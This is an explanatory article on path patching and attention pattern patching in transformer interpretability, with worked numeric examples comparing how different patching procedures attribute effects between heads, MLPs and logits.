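# Path patching and attention pattern patching: tracing information routes inside transformers

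## What a transformer computes and what activation patching measures

Path patching and attention pattern patching are methods for tracing how information moves inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. Both methods grew out of activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. Path patching replaces values only along chosen connections between parts of the network. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word to another, and attention pattern patching replaces only the weights that determine how much a head draws on each word.

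### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Most patching experiments treat heads and MLPs as their components, or nodes.

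No component replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at a token position is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out for layer L in a form equivalent to this:

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and each Attn term is the sum of that layer's heads. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model does this at every position, and the prediction for the next word comes from the last position.

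*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The thirtieth layer can still read what the third layer added unless a component in between cancels it, so every component can pass information directly to every later layer. The paper's formulas, like the one above, leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it.

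An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

Take a head that is computing its output for position i, the destination. It multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the stream at each position j by two other matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value vector. The attention score between i and j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, divided by the square root of their dimension. The head ignores positions after i, since later words must not influence earlier predictions. A softmax over the remaining scores then gives the attention pattern, a set of weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one for each destination. With these weights the head averages the value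 vectors, and an output matrix W_O converts the average into what the head adds to the stream:

outputᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ), where vⱼ = W_V xⱼ and xⱼ is the residual stream at j

Suppose that at the last word of "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head puts weight 0.9 on "Tower" and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest. The vector it adds to the last position is then mostly the value vector from "Tower", passed through W_O. The weights determine where the information comes from, and the value vectors determine what it is. Elhage and colleagues call these "completely separable", but the head computes both from the same residual stream, so a change earlier in the model will usually shift both.

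Current models vary the design of attention and MLPs. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into a "mixture of experts". Barez and colleagues treat these as variants of the same two modules.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the technique with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". Let the first be the source input and the second the base input. To test one head, a researcher runs the model three times:

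1. Run the model on the source input and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the base input and record the logits.
3. Run it on the base input again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and record the logits again.

In the third run, everything before the head matches the second run, and everything after it is recomputed from the altered residual stream. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the head's output carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later parts of the model used it. The researcher repeats the third run for every head, or for every MLP, and maps the effects. Researchers replace activations position by position, so they choose prompts with the same number of tokens.

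Terminology varies between papers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the terms "base" and "source". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the base the "destination" and lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the names for the procedure.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers often rescale it:

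normalised effect = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the base run to the source run's result. If the logit difference is +3 on the source input, −3 on the base input and +1 in the patched run, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Scores above 1 or below 0 also occur, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a patch can overshoot or move the result in the wrong direction. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies the measure head by head to models that take images as well as text.

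Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other metrics. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit in favour of "Paris" scores one unit whatever the other components contribute. With probabilities, the same +2 on a logit can produce a rise of one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one answer's logit from the other's also cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally. Zhang and Nanda compared the two metrics on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Two of these heads work against the right answer in a name-completion task. In the version that swapped names, the experiment identified both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

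A patch that merely broke the model would pull the two logits together and bring their difference to 0. In the example above, it would score 0.5 on this metric even though no information about Paris had arrived. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Noising and denoising

The clean prompt is one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Denoising puts clean activations into an otherwise corrupted run to find which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into an otherwise clean run, and the patches that break the behaviour show which clean activations the model needs to produce it.

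Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both supply the right value. Denoising A alone has no effect, since B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A has no effect because B still supplies the right value. Real transformers contain backup heads of this kind, and a noising experiment can miss them.

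Their other toy case shows how a late component can hide earlier ones. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single MLP neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects every clean component before it. When only the head's clean output is patched in, "Peace" is still corrupted, so the neuron doesn't receive the full combination.

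Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put the distinction into formulas. Write Y(x) for the output score on input x, and Y(x, M(x′)) for the score on x when component M has its value from x′. With clean input a and corrupted input a′:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The gap between the two is an interaction effect, the part that depends on the state of the rest of the model. Its size varies with the prompts. The team ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each procedure and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, 0.919 when two names traded places, and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt had random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with random names was only 0.15. The direction therefore hardly affects which heads look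 important when the prompts are similar, but a ranking from very different prompts means little unless the researcher states the direction.

### What the source input decides

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead locates the parts that track the language. Patching does not detect components that behave the same on both prompts, even if the model needs them. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that process the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country.

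Indirect object identification, a much-studied test task, allows finer choices. The model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Small changes to the names in the second prompt alter what the experiment can find:

| Names in the second prompt | What changes | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, the first name | The identity and position of the answer |
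| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes John, still the second name | The identity of the answer but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names differ and none repeats | All components relevant to the task |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration and broad ones for confirming a finished hypothesis. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments use two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps the option's content.

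Some experimenters corrupt the original prompt instead of using a second one. In their 2022 work on factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching several neighbouring MLPs at a time. Noise produced peak effects two to five times as high as swaps did. On the name task, the two methods identified different heads. Under noise, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, where its normal mechanisms stop working, and they recommend swaps.

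An experimenter can also replace a component's value with a constant instead of the source value, using either zero or the component's average over a dataset. This is called ablation, and it removes everything the component carries, including information unrelated to the task. The average is slightly better because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablating a component and patching it can lead to opposite conclusions. In the mathematical model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the effect of patching depends on the contrast between a component's values on the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on the value already present, and neither effect bounds the other. For example, if ten components each carry enough contrast to flip the answer, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may change nothing.

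### From drug trials to neural networks

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery is the natural indirect effect. Doctors can rarely measure it, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

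Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, noted that language models don't have this problem because an experimenter can rerun them under any intervention. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to its value from the "man" prompt, and calculated the relative change in the ratio. This intervention is the same as activation patching. For attention heads, they used a related pronoun task and altered only the attention weights. Altering ten heads of GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of altering all 144.

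In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, also intervened on a language model, but to test whether it carried out a particular algorithm for reasoning about word meaning and negation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method, called an interchange intervention, with a network that adds three numbers. If the network stores the sum of the first two at some location before adding the third, then running it on (1, 2, 3) with that location's content replaced by its content from a run on (4, 5, 6) should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This test goes further than mediation analysis, which measures the size of an effect, because the hypothesis predicts an exact output for every pair of inputs and a single wrong sum counts against it.

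### Where the full output patch stops

In full output patching, the researcher replaces everything a head adds to the residual stream and lets all later components respond. A large effect shows that the head's output mattered for the difference between the two prompts, but not which route its influence took. Head A might influence the answer only through a later component B, or it might act on the answer directly while B reads A's output and amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two arrangements.

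Small effects are also hard to interpret. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the name task, using swapped names, they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. They concluded that recovering the full circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out the task, requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

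The patch also doesn't show whether the effect came from the head's attention pattern or its value vectors. The stored output is W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ) from the source run, which already combines that run's attention weights and value vectors. If inserting it turns "Rome" into "Paris", the head may have attended to a different position on the source prompt, or it may have attended to the same position, where the value vector carried information about a different landmark. The patched logits would be the same either way.

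## How path patching changes one connection at a time

Path patching changes the input of only one later component, whereas a full output patch changes the input of every later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, an earlier head A contributes just one term to the input of a later head B. The edge from A to B is this term as it enters B. To patch the edge, a researcher replaces the term with its value from another prompt, but only in B's input. A is the sender and B is the receiver.

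In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define patching a node as replacing its value as an input to all its children, the components that read it directly. Patching an edge replaces that value only as one particular input to one child. Patching a node is therefore the same as simultaneously patching every edge that leaves it.

In a transformer, the components between the sender and the receiver also read the sender's output and add their own output to the residual stream, so the researcher has to decide which of them may respond to the patch. Several procedures called "path patching" make this choice differently, and the same pair of heads can receive different scores as a result.

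### The four runs

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the name-completion task described above. Their base input is an ordinary sentence of the task, in which one name occurs twice. Their source input is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer. Suppose the sender is a head in layer 7 and the receiver a head in layer 9. The experiment then takes four runs of the model:

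1. Run the model on the source input and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the base input and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the base input again, with the sender's output from the source run in place of its own. Freeze every other head, which means holding its output at the value from run 2, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
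4. Run it on the base input once more, with the sender back to normal, and set only the receiver's input to the saved value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and record the logits.

The freezing in run 3 isolates the edge. Without it, a head in layer 8 could read the sender's altered output and change its own output, which would alter the receiver's input. A frozen head adds the same vector to the stream as it did on the base input. The receiver is also frozen in this run. The researcher saves the value it would have computed, and the model continues with the value from the base input.

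Run 4 is a normal run on the base input except that the receiver's input is changed. Any change in the logits must therefore come from the sender through this receiver. The measurement includes only the direct connection from the sender to the receiver, but it includes every route from the receiver to the logits.

Wang and colleagues score an edge by comparing the logit difference in run 4 with that of the unpatched model, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Because the base input is the intact sentence, this is noising, and patching an edge that helps the model lowers the logit difference. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how language models complete syllogisms, patches in the same direction, so a negative score there means that a head supports the right answer.

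Either end of the edge can be a set of components. With several receivers, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues computes a saved value for each one separately, then installs all of them in run 4. If one receiver is in layer 9 and another in layer 10, the layer 10 receiver keeps its saved value even though the layer 9 receiver has changed, so the measurement excludes influence that passes from one receiver to another.

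### Queries, keys, values and the final stream

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values separately from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues treat the three as separate receivers because changing each has a different effect. The edge carries information only within a position. If the sender writes to the stream at the word "gave" and all other heads are frozen, the patch alters the stream only at "gave". Changing the receiver's query there affects which words the head attends to from "gave". Changing the key affects how much later words attend to "gave", and changing the value affects what information they receive from it when they do.

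In run 4 the researcher can therefore replace only the receiver's queries and let it compute keys and values from the unpatched stream. If this has a large effect, the sender helps to direct the receiver's attention. If replacing only the values has a large effect, the sender supplies some of the content that the receiver moves. In Li and Janson's notation, an edge is identified by its sender, its receiver and whether it enters the receiver's queries, keys or values, so three edges can run from one head to another.

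Query and key effects need not add up, because the attention score multiplies the two. Suppose a patch changes the query by Δq and the key by Δk. Leaving out the constant that scales it, the new score is

(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

Patching only the query produces the term Δq·k, and patching only the key produces q·Δk. The term Δq·Δk appears only when both change. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes such a case in the name-completion task. The queries of the heads that copy the answer carry information about which name is repeated, and their keys carry information about which name stands where. The heads need both to find the right name.

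The receiver can also be the final residual stream, the sum from which the model computes its logits. No component follows it, so run 4 only applies the last layer normalisation and the output matrix, and the logits from run 3 would work just as well. Wang and colleagues use this version to measure a head's direct effect on the prediction.

A search usually begins with the connections from heads to the logits. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a procedure that patches every head to the logits, one at a time, and selects the heads with the largest effects. The selected heads then become the receivers, and every earlier head is patched to them. Each repetition moves the search one connection further back from the output.

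### A worked example

A network of four numbers is enough to show what these patches measure. Let h be the sender, r the receiver, p a component between them and y the output:

p = 2h

r = max(0, h + p − 2)

y = r + h

On the base input, h = 1, so p = 2, r = 1 and y = 2. On the source input, h, p, r and y are all 0. A full output patch sets h to 0 for everything that reads it, so y falls from 2 to 0.

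The sender can reach the output directly, through r, or through p and then r. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, who extend the method to hypotheses about whole sets of paths, separate such routes by giving each its own copy of the input. Applied to this network, their device gives

y = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 2) + h₃

where h₁ feeds r directly, h₂ feeds r through p, and h₃ feeds y directly. Patching one path means setting its copy to 0 and leaving the others at 1.

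| Path patched | r | y | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| h to r directly | max(0, 0 + 2 − 2) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h to r through p | max(0, 1 + 0 − 2) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h to y directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both routes into r | max(0, 0 + 0 − 2) = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The effects of the three single paths sum to 3, but the full patch lowers y by only 2, because r is nonlinear. Cutting either of r's two inputs brings it to 0, its minimum, so cutting both lowers y by 1, the same as cutting either one.

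In the opposite direction, the separate effects sum to less than the full effect. With h = 0 as the base and h = 1 as the source, the full patch raises y from 0 to 2. Patching h to r directly gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 2) = 0, and patching through p gives max(0, 0 + 2 − 2) = 0, so neither route has any effect alone. Only the direct path to y has an effect, and the three effects sum to 1. This is the AND gate from the discussion of noising and denoising, except that its inputs are two routes from the same sender.

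The discrepancy disappears when the change is small enough. If h is 1 on the base input and 0.9 on the source, r stays above 0, where it is linear. The three paths then lower y by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to the full effect of 0.4. In a real network, a researcher rarely knows beforehand whether a patch is small enough for the effects to add up. A path's score is the effect of changing that path while everything else stays at its base value, and it can't be read as the path's share of a total.

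### Procedures that share the name

The version with h = 0.9 also shows how the procedures differ. Suppose we want to measure how much h affects y through r. The direct edge contributes 0.1 and the route through p contributes 0.2, so the measured effect is 0.1 if p is held fixed and 0.3 if p is recomputed.

Wang and colleagues freeze heads and recompute MLPs, so the result depends on which kind of component p is. If p is a head, it keeps its base value and y falls by 0.1, whereas an MLP responds to the patch and y falls by 0.3. An edge in their sense therefore includes the direct connection through the residual stream and every detour that passes through MLPs but no other head. This suits their aim of explaining the attention heads, and they did not intervene on MLPs in any of their experiments. An MLP works within one position, so a detour through it doesn't move information to another word.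 It can still transform the information, and the procedure counts the result as part of the sender's effect.

Nanda uses the name direct path patching for a stricter procedure. In effect, the researcher copies the residual stream just before the receiver, subtracts the sender's base output from the copy, adds its source output, and gives the copy to the receiver. Every other component reads the original, so nothing between sender and receiver can respond, and y falls by 0.1 whatever p is. The edge patch defined by Li and Janson gives the same result. A score near zero with either method rules out an effect of the direct connection on the prompts tested, but the sender may still influence the receiver through an MLP.

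When the receiver is the logits, the strict version reduces to a simple calculation. Multiplying a head's output by the model's output matrix gives the amount the head adds to each logit, known as its direct logit attribution. Nanda points out that the effect of the direct path is the difference in this quantity between the two prompts. This is exact only if the final layer normalisation keeps its scale fixed during the patch. Wang and colleagues recompute the scale, so a patch that changes the norm of the residual stream also rescales every other component's contribution.

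In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) study how models choose the next premise or rule in a written proof. They run the model on the clean prompt, but replace the sender's output with its output from a corrupted prompt. They freeze nothing, so every later component can respond to the change, and they save the receiver's altered output. Then they insert that output into a second clean run. In the small network, this procedure lowers y by 0.3, whether p is a head or an MLP. Their score for a pair of heads is equivalent to the normalised effect defined earlier, averaged over prompts, with the clean prompt as the base and the corrupted prompt as the source.

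Nguyen and colleagues call this a total effect because it covers every route from sender to receiver. It is narrower than the effect of a full output patch, which also includes the sender's influence on the output through routes that avoid the receiver (0.4 in the small network). They state that the score "does not establish direct communication between the two heads". For example, one link in their diagrams runs from head 2 of layer 10 to head 23 of layer 14, and any head or MLP in the three layers between them could have relayed the information.

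They add that the score can't exceed the receiver's influence on the output, so it favours pairs with a strong receiver. The four-run procedure has the same bias, since it also measures the effect at the logits. A sender may control a receiver completely and still score low if the receiver hardly affects the answer.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a definition general enough to cover all these versions. They describe path patching as a recursive interchange intervention: the value that the researcher inserts comes from a run that already contained an intervention. With base input b, source input s, senders H, receiver R and a set F of frozen components, it has two steps:

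r* = the value of R on b, with H at its values from s and F at its values from b

patched output = the output on b, with R set to r*

The definition does not specify what F contains. If F contains all the other heads, the result is Wang and colleagues' procedure. If it contains every other component between sender and receiver, the result is the strict edge patch. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler experiments leave F empty, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

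| Procedure | Held at base values | Counted as the sender's effect on the receiver | Fall in y through r, source h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All other heads | The plain connection and routes through MLPs | 0.1 if p is a head, 0.3 if p is an MLP |
| Nanda; Li and Janson | Everything between sender and receiver | The plain connection only | 0.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Nothing | Every route | 0.3 |
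| Geiger and colleagues | Any chosen set F | Every route that avoids F | 0.1 if F contains p, otherwise 0.3 |

The result also depends on the value at which a component is frozen. All the procedures in the table that freeze components hold them at their base values, but Geiger and colleagues' general definition of direct effects holds the intermediate variable at the value it takes after the change. In the original example, where h drops from 1 to 0, the two conventions give different direct effects of h on r. If p is held at its base value of 2, r falls from 1 to 0, but if p is held at its source value of 0, r is 0 for either value of h, so the direct effect is zero. The difference of one unit is an interaction effect, since the effect of h on r depends on the value of p.

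A paper's short description of its method does not always show which version of path patching it used. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* cites Wang and colleagues and describes the procedure as freezing "non-targeted activations". Taken literally, that would include the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues recompute. The same kind of arrow can therefore mean different things in two circuit diagrams. An arrow from A to B can mean "B reads what A wrote", which a strict edge patch supports, or "B depends on A, by whatever route", which a total-effect patch supports.

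Even the strict version does not isolate a complete path from the input to the output. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) objects that patching an edge changes all the paths that share it. In the small network, the edge from r to y lies on both h → r → y and h → p → r → y. Replacing r's contribution to y with its source value changes both paths, so the result does not show which one carried the information. The paper's technique, Isolating Path Effects, alters the messages along one entire path, from the token embeddings to the logits, to remove or replace the effect of that path alone.

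### Telling mediation from amplification

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then patching single components, and finally using path patching to find out which of these components interact. Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. In the first, which they call mediation, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the second, amplification or calibration, A affects C directly, while B strengthens A's signal or partly cancels it.

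The arithmetic is easy to follow with a linear example. Let A be 1 on the base input and 0 on the source, and let the three arrangements have the same total effect:

| Arrangement | Full patch of A | A to C directly | A to B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: B = 3A, C = B | C falls by 3 | No change | C falls by 3 |
| Amplification: B = 2A, C = A + B | C falls by 3 | C falls by 1 | C falls by 2 |
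| Calibration: B = −2A, C = 5A + B | C falls by 3 | C falls by 5 | C rises by 2 |

The full patch of A gives 3 in all three arrangements. Patching only the direct path has no effect under mediation and some effect under the other two. Patching the path through B then shows whether B adds to A's signal or works against it. In a network this small, a full patch of B would also show the difference. In a transformer, B reads from many other components too, and patching its whole output replaces what it took from all of them, so the size of the effect does not show how much of it came from A.

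The test works with the four-run method if B is an attention head, because the method freezes B. If B is an MLP, it recomputes during run 3. With A as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver, B's response then counts as part of A's direct effect, and the result is a fall of 3 in all three arrangements, the same as with the full patch. To distinguish mediation by an MLP from amplification by one, the researcher has to freeze the MLP or patch the single edge.

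Path patching can also confirm the connections in the "Nobel Peace Prize" toy circuit, which has one head and one neuron. Ordinary noising does not show whether the head, the neuron, or both depend on the vector for "Peace". Path patching can test the two connections separately.

In denoising, the researcher starts from a corrupted prompt and needs to restore only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. The head then computes its correct output and passes it to the neuron. In noising, the researcher starts from the clean prompt and corrupts everything else, so three connections have to stay intact, including the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising has to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, because the later parts then recover by themselves, whereas noising has to leave every connection in the circuit intact. A researcher who reports the two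 restored paths as the whole circuit would leave out the connection between the head and the neuron.

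## How attention pattern patching separates where a head looks from what it carries

To patch a head's attention pattern, a researcher runs the model on the source input and stores the head's attention weights, then runs it on the base input with the stored weights in place of the head's own. The head still averages value vectors from the base input, and everything after it is recomputed. Any change in the answer therefore comes from where the head attends.

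Transformers devote much of their capacity to choosing where to attend. Nanda points out that W_Q and W_K make up a sixth of the parameters in a standard layer. Nanda also describes "mover" heads, whose main work is to find the right word in the context, which they then simply copy to the output. Patching such a head's full output tests the search and the copying together, while patching only its attention pattern tests the search alone.

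### Pattern, value and cross terms

Write Aⱼ and vⱼ for a head's weights and value vectors on the base input, and A′ⱼ and v′ⱼ for those on the source input, all at one destination. The output matrix W_O multiplies every term alike, so it can be left out. When both weights and values move from base to source, the head's output changes by

Σⱼ A′ⱼv′ⱼ − Σⱼ Aⱼvⱼ = Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ Aⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ) + Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ)(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

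The first sum is the pattern term, the effect of new attention weights on old values. The second is the value term, the effect of new values under old attention weights. The third is a cross term, which is nonzero only if the head changes its attention to a position whose content has also changed. A full output patch includes all three terms, while a pattern patch includes only the first.

Take a head that attends to two positions and has single numbers as values:

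| Patch | Weights | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, −1) | −0.6 | |
| Pattern only | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, −1) | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Values only | (0.2, 0.8) | (3, −1) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Full output | (0.9, 0.1) | (3, −1) | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The two separate patches account for 1.8 of the total change of 3.2. The remaining 1.4 is the cross term, which is the increase in the first position's weight (0.7) multiplied by the increase in its value (2).

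Whether a pattern patch includes the cross term depends on the direction of the patch. If the researcher swaps base and source, the head's output starts at 2.6. A pattern patch then changes the weights to (0.2, 0.8) but keeps the values (3, −1), so the output falls to −0.2, a change of 2.8. This is 88% of the full change, compared with 44% in the original direction, because the pattern patch now includes the cross term.

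The split is exact at the head's output but may not be exact at the logits. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, output − 1). It gives 0 in the base run, after the pattern patch and after the value patch, but 1.6 after the full patch, so neither part has any effect alone. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) therefore warn in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that the effects of their separate pattern and content patches do not add up to the complete effect.

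With suitable inputs, a pattern patch and an output patch predict different answers. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, test a model that follows links in a graph. On the source input, the walk has reached node C, which leads to D, so the unpatched model should answer D. On the base input, the walk has reached node A, which leads to B, so it should answer B. The base graph also contains C, but there C leads to E. The source pattern sends the head to the record for C, which points to E in the base input, so a pattern patch should change the answer from B to E. An output patch should instead bring over D from the source run. Most of their patches produced the predicted answer. An answer of E is good evidence that the pattern patch changed where the head looked, because neither unpatched run gives E and a patch that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely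 to produce it so often.

### From the whole pattern to a single weight

An attention pattern is a table of weights, with a row for each destination position and a column for each position the head can attend to. Researchers can use TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability experiments, to patch the whole pattern, one row or a single weight, as well as a head's queries, keys, values or output. The number of runs grows quickly as the patched part gets smaller. The last column below counts the patches needed to cover every head of GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt.

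| Target | What changes in the pattern | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pattern | Every weight of the head | 144 |
| One row | Every weight at one destination | 2,160 |
| One weight | One destination's weight on one position | 17,280 |
| One score, before the softmax | One row, because the softmax rescales the others | 17,280 |
| One query | One row, recomputed from the source query and the base keys | 2,160 |
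| One key | The rows of that position and all later ones | 2,160 |

Researchers can patch whole attention patterns to find the heads whose attention matters, then patch single attention weights to find which connections matter. TheSecond step gives one result for each head and pair of positions, though on long prompts researchers usually estimate these results from gradients.

After patching only one weight, the weights no longer add up to one. In the two-position example, replacing the first weight gives (0.9, 0.8), which adds up to 1.7. The output is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, a change of 0.70. Dividing both weights by 1.7 restores a sum of one and gives (0.53, 0.47). The output is then about 0.06, a change of about 0.66.

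The difference looks minor here only because the two values lie on either side of zero. If we add 5 to both, they become 6 and 4, and the base output becomes 4.4. Without renormalising, the patched output is 0.9 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.6, a change of 4.2. The shared 5 accounts for 3.5 of that change, because the weights now sum to 1.7 instead of 1. With renormalising, the change is still 0.66. Real heads often have such a shared part. Some models add a fixed bias to every value vector, and as long as the weights sum to one, this bias contributes the same amount to the output whatever the pattern is. Nanda worries about patching single weights because later components may rely on this constant.

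Nanda's suggested remedies include renormalising, separating the value bias from the pattern (which TransformerLens does automatically), and subtracting the average value vector over a dataset. Replacing a whole row doesn't create the problem, because the source row already sums to one.

### Scores instead of weights

A researcher can avoid the problem by patching the attention score before the softmax, because the softmax then produces weights that sum to one. But adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the pattern unchanged, so a single score is meaningful only relative to the others in its row. If the source run's scores have a different baseline from the base run's, copying one score across also copies that difference.

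Suppose that the base scores are 0 and 1.39, which give the weights (0.2, 0.8). Each pair of source scores below gives exactly the same source pattern, (0.9, 0.1), but patching only the first score has three different results:

| Source scores | Weights after the patch | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and −2.20 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0 |
| 2.20 and 0 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.98 |
| 4.50 and 2.30 | (0.96, 0.04) | 1.51 |

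Nanda thinks large differences in baseline are unlikely when the two prompts are well chosen. Nanda also argues that patching weights tests the importance of a connection more directly, because its immediate effect is only to scale a value vector. The choice between patching scores and patching weights matters only for partial patches. If the researcher replaces all the scores in a row, the softmax returns the source row, which has the same effect as patching the row of weights.

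The first line of the table also includes a change that a score patch misses for a different reason. The first position's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.9 although its own score stays at 0, because the competing score falls. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in a method that explains scores. Understanding why a head attended to one position may require finding out why it did not attend to the others, and the method does not yet identify these inhibitory effects automatically.

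### Queries and keys

The pattern depends on both queries and keys, and patching them separately shows whether a change in the pattern comes from the queries or the keys. A query patch combines the source run's queries with the base run's keys, which tests whether a change in what the head looks for alters the pattern. A key patch combines the base run's queries with the source run's keys, which tests whether a change at the positions being attended to alters it. Replacing all of a head's queries and keys reproduces the source pattern exactly, so the combined patch is the same as patching the whole pattern. As in path patching, the effects of the two separate patches need not add up to the effect of the combined patch.

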